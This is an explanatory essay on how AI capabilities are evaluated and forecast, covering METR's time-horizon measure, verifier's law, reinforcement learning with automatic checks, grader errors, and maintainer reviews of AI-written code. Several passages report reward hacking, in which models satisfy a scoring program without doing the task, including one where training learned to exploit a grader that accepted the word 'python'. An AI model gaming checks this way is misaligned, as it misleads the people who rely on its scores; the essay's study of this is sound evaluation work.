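# Predicting AI capabilities from evaluations, and using better models to build them

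## What evaluations are and how forecasts are made from them

An evaluation gives an AI model tasks and scores what it does. Developers use evaluations to compare a new model with the last one, and many have committed to choosing their safety measures partly by the results. Forecasters arrange the same scores by date and extrapolate from them. Some of the best-known claims about the speed of AI progress are based on these extrapolations.

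In an evaluation, a model attempts tasks in an environment, which is the computer, files, tools and limits it works within. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, turns each attempt into a score. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, shared set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so scores from different models are comparable.

A program can grade attempts consistently and at low cost, but somebody has to define success beforehand. This is easy enough for easy-to-verify tasks, which a grader can score quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. For a hard-to-specify task, such as choosing a research direction, nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a result good. Evaluations have therefore concentrated on easy-to-verify tasks. Rohit Krishnan, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, compared most evaluations to school exams and said that both are used because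 they are easier to grade.

### One coding task, from prompt to score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks assembled at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one task, named munge_data, the model receives example files of data in one format and the same data in another, and has to write a Python script that converts the first format into the second. The model must infer the conversion rules from the examples. The task takes a skilled human 56 minutes.

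METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so the model can keep working after it reads the prompt. The model might open the files, write a script, run it, get an error and revise the script, until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may produce. A program then scores the result. If the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR counts the run as a success when it reaches the target that human testers also aimed for.

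One run is weak evidence, because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's success rate on a task is the share of runs it passes.

A model can also fail a task for mundane reasons. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, may cut off its output, or the model may misuse its tools in a way that a small change to the instructions would fix. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and scaffolding to draw out what a model can do, and poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR works on elicitation using a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before they run the larger test set.

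Conversely, a model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Even a fully automatic test therefore needs human judgement, and METR expects to spend at least one to two weeks on each model.

### From scores to a date

Percentage scores are a poor measure of progress because a rise from 40% to 60% may mean a great deal or very little, depending on which tasks the evaluation includes. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so the time horizon reflects the difficulty of the work rather than the model's speed. The model typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

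To get the human times, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of their successful times. These people had no prior context for the tasks, so a two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a new hire two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own coding issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

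The next step is a curve for each model. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit

p(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, which is what makes *h* the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's model o3 the fit gave 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, and with that steepness the curve gives o3 a chance of roughly 64% on a 56-minute task like munge_data.

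To make a forecast, researchers plot these horizons against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes a constant doubling time. From GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). They then extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or about six and a half doublings. At the fitted rate, these would take a little under four years from o3's release, until the end of 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the fitted line.

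A more recent forecast started from METR's chart in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year over the long run, and at that rate the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that the trend had sped up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she was already revising this forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

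Cotra was right not to take the rise from five hours to twelve in that time literally as a doubling every two months, because the 95% interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum for a benchmark to separate models. METR had just tried to postpone this with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy reward hacks. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated too. Since May, the chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

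In November 2026 METR published a further update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

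### What the extension assumes

Many people rely on this one chart, so the assumptions behind extrapolating from it matter. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as regarding METR's benchmark as the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Extrapolating a time horizon assumes that its growth rate will persist, and forecasters disagree about what that rate is. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. The period used to estimate the rate largely determines the forecast. Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 12, one of 135 days by about 42, and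 tenfold annual growth by 100.

Choosing which curve to extrapolate requires a view about what causes the growth. One likely cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to make attempts like those that pass an automatic check more likely. The LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. METR found that an exponential fits its data (to March 2025) much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve, but this doesn't show whether growth will slow, because the early part of a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential. Small differences in the early data also lead to very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

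Errors in the horizons themselves have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 207 days per doubling, a shift of that size moves a forecast date by about eight months, and a tenfold error moves it by less than two years.

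A tenfold increase in human time also has to represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated task difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to linear. The finding affects interpretations of past progress more than forecasts from today's horizons, though nobody can check the relation beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

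The most doubtful assumption is that the tasks represent the work people care about. Every task in the 2025 suite had automatic scoring, which Kwa and colleagues noted is rare for realistic tasks. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, but cautioned that the index behind this figure measures easy-to-verify tasks and may overstate the real gain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, so extrapolated horizons far exceed what AI manages in companies' real research.

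Employers can make this sort of inference about people because centuries of hiring have shown which exam results go with which abilities. An accounting degree, for example, predicts passable accounting. Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that nobody has that experience with language models, and that the correlations that hold in people need not hold in models.

### Two readings of one complaint

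In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (Second Thoughts, 2025), Steve Newman complained that AI tests "only measure things that are easy to measure". His examples of what they missed were everyday tasks, such as planning a child's summer around camp dates, friends' schedules and the child's own interests. He knew of no benchmark that required insightful writing, judgement or continuous learning.

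Newman's essay makes two claims that people who repeat the complaint tend to conflate. The first is that forecasters can't predict a capability that has no test, because they have no past scores to extrapolate from. One of Newman's headings is "We Cannot Predict What We Cannot Describe". The second is that measurement affects which capabilities improve. Newman wrote that AI systems quickly approach full marks because developers can most easily train them where success is easy to measure. On this reading, tests become training targets, and capability grows where tests exist.

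The first claim is close to trivially true of trend extension, which needs at least two data points. It is interesting only if it also rules out every other way of forecasting, and that is open to dispute because a forecaster might reason from results on related tests.

The second claim needs evidence about training, and *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, provides some. Epoch found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. It found none on WeirdML V2 in a setup without external tools, which recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. These results fit the claim but don't establish it. Developers had deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so the effect of that choice is hard to separate from the effect of easy checking. Epoch also had only about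 a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

Work can also be hard even when its result is easy to check. A mathematician who commented on Newman's essay in Second Thoughts objected to the idea that proving a famous conjecture takes no judgement or creativity. Others may be able to verify the finished proof, but finding it can require the abilities that Newman listed as unmeasured. If training on checkable results builds those abilities and they carry over to other work, the second claim is wrong, however narrow the training was.

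One of these claims can be true while the other is false. If no test of negotiation existed, for example, models might still become good at it as a by-product of training on other things. The first claim could then be true and the second false, and forecasters would be surprised by a skill that nobody had tracked. Alternatively, models might stay poor at negotiation because developers had no signal to train on, as the second claim holds. A forecaster who understood this could use it to predict the stagnation correctly without any test, so the strong form of the first claim would be false.

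Both could also hold if some unknown fraction of the gains in other skills carried over to negotiation, or both fail if negotiation improved in step with tested skills and forecasters could estimate it from those skills' test results.

A negotiation test would measure how well models negotiate, giving forecasters their first data point. It would also give developers something to train on, and if they did so, the trend in later scores would be partly a result of creating the test.

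## Why tasks that are easy to check are easier to train on

Newman claims that capability grows where tests exist. The usual explanation is that developers can turn a check into a training signal. That is broadly right, but people mean several things by "easy to check", and a model may learn nothing from a task that a program can check in a second.

### Measuring, specifying and verifying

A task is easy to measure if somebody can get a number from the result with little effort, whether or not the number reflects what they care about. Specifying a task means saying in advance what makes a result good, and verifying means deciding whether a particular attempt succeeded. A sudoku is easy to measure, specify and verify, but most work is easy in only some of these ways.

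| Task | Easy to measure? | Easy to specify? | Easy to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | Yes: count the broken rules | Yes: the rules fit in a sentence | Yes |
| Building a website | Yes: loading time, error messages | Only in part | Yes, for what a visitor sees |
| Documenting a program | Yes: length, share of functions covered | No: it depends on what readers know | No: somebody has to try to use it |
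| Getting the facts right in a long essay | No: counting errors means finding them | Yes: every statement must be true | No: checking may take longer than writing |
| Designing a healthy diet | Yes: body weight | Roughly: a longer, healthier life | No: the result takes years |

Most of these examples come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei observed that a team of engineers takes years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anybody can quickly see whether the site works. But a visitor sees only part of what matters. In the 2026 interview *Andrej Karpathy: From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an app he had a coding agent build. Users signed in through Google and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service, and the agent's code matched payments to accounts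 by email address. A tester with the same address on both services would have found nothing wrong, but a customer with two addresses would have paid and received no credits.

Easy measurements of documentation quality can be misleading. A program can confirm that every function has an entry and that the sample code runs, but a newcomer may still be unable to use the software. A model trained on those checks would learn to produce entries and working samples, and its explanations would become clearer only by chance.

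A check can also be easy to run but badly specified. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker Heiner described a task whose grader accepted a phone number only in one exact format, which the instructions didn't mention. Anthropic's small model Haiku and its much stronger model Fable both scored 20%. By Heiner's account, Fable did the task correctly 80% of the time but lost marks for writing the number in a different format. The scores therefore hid the difference in ability that the check was supposed to measure.

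People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. Somebody still has to choose what goes into them. The programmer Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, so he calls correctness ultimately subjective.

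### Verifier's law

Wei proposed what he called verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose here, since verifiability has no unit, but Wei did list five properties that make a task more trainable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
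- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing.

As evidence, Wei pointed out that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. He wrote that virtually all the popular ones from the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular.

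That remark weakens his evidence considerably. Suppose 98 of 100 popular benchmarks are easy to verify and models have solved 90 of the 98. This supports the law only if models do worse on benchmarks that are hard to verify, and the other two are too few to show that. If verifiability made no difference to training, but researchers still preferred benchmarks they could score easily, the record would look much the same. Popularity may also have caused some of the progress, since developers work hardest on the benchmarks that everybody reports.

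The law could still be true, and the better argument for it comes from how training works. Wei argued briefly that when a task has these properties, developers can make many updates to a model, each containing a lot of information.

### How a check becomes a training signal

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book organised around failed training runs, distinguishes three ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In preference tuning, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the first model's outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores them, for example by running a unit test (a small program that runs part of the code and checks its output) or by comparing an answer with an answer key.

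The most common recipe for the last of these is group relative policy optimization. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps:

1. The model makes a group of separate attempts at the same task, for example 16.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
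4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failing attempt about −0.6. Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer, training reinforces that reasoning too.

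The speed and scale of checking matter because training can involve millions of attempts. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) trained models on a collection of over 3 million mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. One full pass would produce more than 48 million attempts. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 8 million hours to grade them, or about 4,000 working years.

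#### Tasks the model always or never solves

An attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with the average for its group. If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all 16 pass.

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt passes. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest, at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Mahrooghi and colleagues showed that the size of an update can't exceed a constant times the square root of this variance. At a pass rate of 1%, this limit is a fifth of what it is at 50%.

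For a group of *G* attempts, the probability that all of them get the same score is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 1%, there is an 85% chance that every attempt in a group gets the same result, so the model learns nothing from most groups. At a pass rate of 50%, the chance is about 0.003%. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same reasoning to choose a middle range of difficulty. With groups of eight and a pass rate between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both passes and fails.

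Experiments support the calculation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The training signal vanished, leaving mostly a penalty that discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a second, small model to pick the problems whose scores would vary most. On the collection of 3 million problems, all five models they tested ended up more accurate than with ordinary training and reached ordinary training's accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

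*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems a model never solves and its performance at different points in training. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a model that has improved for any reason will leave fewer problems unsolved.

In Rad and colleagues' equations, a task that starts with no successes never gets any. Training can make a rare success common, but it needs a first success to amplify. The equations treat each task separately, so they leave out a common solution, which is to train on easier tasks until an occasional attempt at the harder one passes. Verma was less successful in training a model of 14 billion parameters on bugs that involved a whole software repository. Training was stable but the model wasn't learning, so Verma switched to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one.

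Other methods try to reduce the waste from uniform groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several, including one that discards these groups and samples new ones, and one that takes a signal from how uncertain the model was about each word. Discarding groups saves computing power but doesn't help with a task that the model never solves. Partial credit helps more because 16 failed attempts can still get different scores, which is why Wei's fifth property matters.

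Keles offers prime factorisation as a counterexample to the view that models can learn any task whose answers can be perfectly verified. A program can check proposed prime factors by multiplying them together. But a wrong answer gives no indication of how wrong it is, and nobody knows a pattern that would lead a model towards the right one. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the criterion instead of verifiability. Wei could reply that factorisation lacks his fifth property, and that his law exempts tasks that are impossible to solve. That reply would make his prediction harder to refute but less useful, because a forecaster often can't tell in advance whether a task is impossible or just unsolved.

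### What a faulty grader does

Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a task are right, and that the grader passes all of these but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 passes, or about 17%, are right.

If half of the attempts were correct, 95% of those the grader passed would be correct. A pass from the same grader is therefore much less reliable on a task the model can barely do than on one it gets right half the time. Developers most want the model to improve on the tasks it can barely do.

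Whether training on these passes mostly teaches the model to be wrong depends on which wrong attempts pass. If the grader's errors are random, the model still learns in the right direction. The average score of all 10,000 attempts is 0.0595. A right attempt always scores 1, far above that average, while wrong attempts score 0.05 on average, slightly below it. Training reinforces the wrong attempts that pass, but similar attempts fail more often and are penalized, so wrong attempts become less likely overall.

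Rad and colleagues generalize this using *J*, the probability that the grader passes a right attempt minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. With random errors, the model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In the example, *J* is 0.95. The errors still slow learning, because they add variation to the scores that has nothing to do with quality. By Rad and colleagues' formula, learning in the example would start about two and a half times more slowly than with a perfect grader.

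Now suppose the 495 wrong attempts pass because they share a feature the grader always accepts, such as a certain phrase. Each of them gets as much reinforcement as a right attempt, and there are almost five times as many of them, so the model mostly learns to produce the phrase.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found across 58 studies of graders' errors that random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors a model could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the scores reversed on 40% of questions still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct scores. In another, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The trained model then got 0.6% of tasks right, compared with 85.6% when the grader didn't make this error.

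Training can tolerate only so many random errors, though. A different model in the same synthesis collapsed when 30% of the scores were wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a smaller effect in programming, where the best average test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when errors of both kinds rose from 5% to 30%. Almost all of these results came from single runs with the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

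Real graders are often worse than the one in the example, even for work that people consider easy to verify. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average, often because of formatting or notation. Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. Error rates can also change during training. One grader that worked without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them had become stronger, so developers who measured its errors only before training would have greatly overestimated how many wrong answers it would catch.

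### Checks that help while the model works

Developers use checks during training. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that easy checking also helps the model later, when it is doing the work. A model can write tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for a very long time. It may still make poor decisions, but few of them ruin the work, because a later test is likely to reveal the problem.

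According to Greenblatt, this works best when the model can easily write good enough tests, running them takes few resources, and small fixes add up to a finished product. Simon Willison (2026) describes on his weblog a case where the tests already existed. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a program for producing web pages. The agent ran around 120 experiments and made the program's main job 53% faster on Lütke's benchmark. Liquid had 974 unit tests, and Willison thought the effort would have been impossible without them. If a change made the program faster but broke something, a test would fail.

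Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers according to who can check them:

| Who can check the work | Example |
|---|---|
| The model itself, while it works | Copying the behaviour of an existing program, whose output it can compare with its own |
| The trainer, but not easily the model | A competition problem in mathematics, for which only the trainer has the answer |
| Nobody, easily | Choosing a research direction |

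The mathematics problem comes from Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability*, which distinguishes training with an answer key from working without one. A program with the key can check an answer instantly, but checking without it is almost as hard as solving the problem again, because a bare number doesn't show how the solver reached it. Developers choosing what to train on can therefore group mathematics with programming, but on many programming tasks the model can still check its work after training. In munge_data, the file-conversion task from METR's suite, it can run its script on the example files and compare the results before submitting anything.

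Greenblatt thinks that being unable to check their own work hurts models' performance much more than the trainer also being unable to check it. If so, verifier's law, which concerns only training, leaves out a large part of why models do well on easy-to-verify tasks. A model may do well on a kind of task it was never trained on if it can test its own results. Evaluators therefore need to record whether the model had tests to run, because providing tests could raise its score without any change in the model.

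#### Tasks that need new ideas

Besides checkability, Greenblatt considers how much a task depends on new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. Much software consists of many separate, straightforward jobs that a model can do one at a time. Algorithm-heavy programs and programs that run across many computers are harder to build in small steps, because somebody has to understand the whole and find a good structure first. Even when tests show that a structure has failed, they rarely help in finding a better one.

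Greenblatt saw the difference when he gave models two very large software projects and one AI research task, all easy to verify. The models kept making progress on the software, despite some poor choices about what to do next. The research task was to improve something people had already optimised well, and the models spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt attributed this to their weakness at finding good ideas and choosing which ones to pursue. He didn't disclose what the tasks were, and three tasks are too few to tell whether the need for ideas or some other difficulty explains the result. Still, the trials suggest that a model can gain much more from checking its work on one task than on another that is equally easy to verify.

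### What developers choose to train on

Verifier's law concerns which tasks developers could train on, but progress also depends on which ones they choose. Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* started from a position close to Wei's. He wrote that older software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task if it can make many attempts, start again after each one and get an automatic reward each time. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other training.

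In the 2026 interview, Karpathy said that models are strong where tasks are verifiable and "labs care". His example was chess, which OpenAI's models played much better by GPT-4 than at GPT-3.5. He attributed the improvement to a huge amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training set, while many people had attributed it to general progress. He was repeating something he had read online, so his account is weak evidence about OpenAI. Still, checkability can't explain the timing, because a program could check chess moves just as easily before the improvement as after it.

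Karpathy also gave an example of a question that leading models still got wrong in spring 2026, even though the answer is trivial to check. When asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, the models recommended walking. Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", a problem Karpathy thought developers had patched. Answers to both questions could always be checked automatically, but developers had little reason to build training around them.

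Economic value helps explain which tasks AI developers focus on. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave two reasons for the dramatic progress in programming: unit tests supply a clear reward, and programming is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on it. In the interview, he added that developers could probably think of many verifiable tasks that they leave out of training because the skills aren't useful enough.

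This makes Wei's evidence even harder to interpret. As with Epoch AI's evidence, the problem is that developers have concentrated on programming, which is valuable and rich in data as well as easy to verify. Skills that are easy to verify but have little commercial value would make a better test. If verifiability is enough, models should improve at these skills about as quickly as at programming, but if Karpathy is right, progress will lag until a developer decides to train on them. A forecaster who accepts his account therefore needs to know something about developers' plans as well as the task.

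Wei seems to have widened his list since 2025. According to the investment firm Founder Collective, he now also asks whether a task is digital, whether people find it easy and whether there is plenty of data. Translation into Tlingit, a language with few speakers, scores badly on data, even if a fluent speaker could judge the result well.

### Training without an automatic check

If developers can train models well without automatic checks, verifiability matters less than Wei suggested. Preference tuning already allows this to some extent, and researchers have recently tried to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that lack such checks.

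*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) presents a training method for fields where no automatic check exists. Models learn to reason from experts' demonstrations, so the method needs experts but not a grader built for the task. Another approach takes the reward from the model itself. In the method that *DARL* (2026) builds on, the model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to a reference answer. Somebody still has to supply that answer, but no program has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

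Gupta and Joshi also describe methods that don't need a known correct answer. The model may answer a question many times and treat its most common answer as correct, or a second model may score the work against a list of criteria. Karpathy expects that a panel of model judges could produce something reasonable even for writing, and that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent.

These methods are evidence against the strongest reading of the law, that models improve only where an automatic check exists. They do little to weaken Wei's actual claim, which is about how easy training is, because each method replaces the check with something that takes more resources or is less reliable. Majority voting, for example, depends on how often the model is already right. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its most common answer is correct, and training on that answer makes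 the model more consistent. But the most common answer is almost certainly wrong when only 1% of attempts are right, so training makes the model more confident in the mistake.

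## The same work graded by tests and by people

If training rewards a model for passing an automatic check, the model should look better by that check than by standards the check leaves out. To test this, researchers have to grade the same work with both a program and a person. Comparing different tasks isn't enough, because the ones that only people can grade may be harder.

Open-source software suits this comparison because its projects already use both tests and people to judge code. Contributors submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code with an explanation. Automatic tests run on it, and then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the code and decides whether to merge it. Benchmarks built from old pull requests usually grade with the tests alone. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for features)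 from 12 projects. Epoch AI describes its grader as running tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

### Eighteen issues, no mergeable change

In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already solved these issues, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the model's changes with the maintainers' tests, which it hid from the model.

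The changes passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read one change for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. METR reported the faults as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Fault | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
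|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed any | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

Changes that passed the tests had much the same faults as changes that failed, except in the core function. METR took this as a hint that passing the tests is little evidence of the other qualities, and it can't be more than a hint because only four changes passed.

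One of the four added a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating an emoji made of several characters as a single unit. It passed 26 thorough test cases, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But the model wrote its own code to count the units when the library already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary checks. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

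On average, the changes that passed the tests needed about 26 minutes of repair, a third of the time the whole task took a person. Across all 15 changes, the average was 42 minutes. METR's staff made these estimates by comparing each change with the human solution, and called them very rough. Still, the estimates suggest that the model had often done a good part of the work even though none of the 15 changes passed human review, so a yes-or-no human grade can mislead too.

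A human grader can't settle every question the tests leave open. For another issue, the model wrote a function that returned its input, while the original returned nothing. The tests didn't cover the difference and the instructions didn't make clear which was right, so METR didn't mark it as a fault in the core function.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did roughly as well on the tests as METR's other evaluations would predict, so the low merge rate probably doesn't mean that METR picked unusually difficult issues. The model's time horizon was about an hour, and it passed the tests on 38% of tasks that averaged 1.3 hours. The comparison is loose, since the maintainers knew their code, unlike the contractors whose work the time horizons are based on.

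Both projects are mature and have unusually high standards for tests and documentation, so the maintainers of a small company's internal tool might have accepted more of these changes. METR also spent only a few hours on the model's instructions and used a basic scaffold. It thought that project-specific instructions with good examples might close part of the gap.

### Maintainers as graders

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, in which four actual maintainers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, and paid a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. It also told them to ignore missing tests, which had counted against every passing change in the first study.

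For the main result, maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the automatic grader, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This would underrate the models if the tests often failed good work, and OpenAI has pointed out that some tests of this kind are too strict because contributors wrote them to validate one specific change. To check for this, METR also had maintainers review some failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue.

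Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means the model's changes were accepted as often as the human ones.

A model that passes the tests on 58 of 100 tasks and gets 23 changes accepted, which is close to the average that METR's figures imply, would have an adjusted acceptance rate of 23/68, or 34%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes passed the tests. The gap between the two graders is 58 − 34 = 24 points, compared with 35 without the adjustment.

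METR's actual figure for the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It was about the same when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

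The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. In the example above, the gap would still be between 16 and 30 points, but its size is less certain than METR's interval suggests.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. But maintainers could have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and that would make the models look worse by comparison. On the other hand, reviewers may also accept some bad work by chance, which the adjustment doesn't correct for.

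Each model had one attempt and no feedback from the reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. METR says it isn't claiming that the models couldn't pass review, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. It concludes only that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues by itself.

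The first study found no mergeable changes, while in the second, roughly half of the changes that passed were mergeable. This difference doesn't show progress, because the human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second, and the second waived the requirement for tests.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap between test results and human grades is a smaller problem for forecasters than a growing one, because it only delays the date when models reach a given standard. If the gap grows, test scores overstate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

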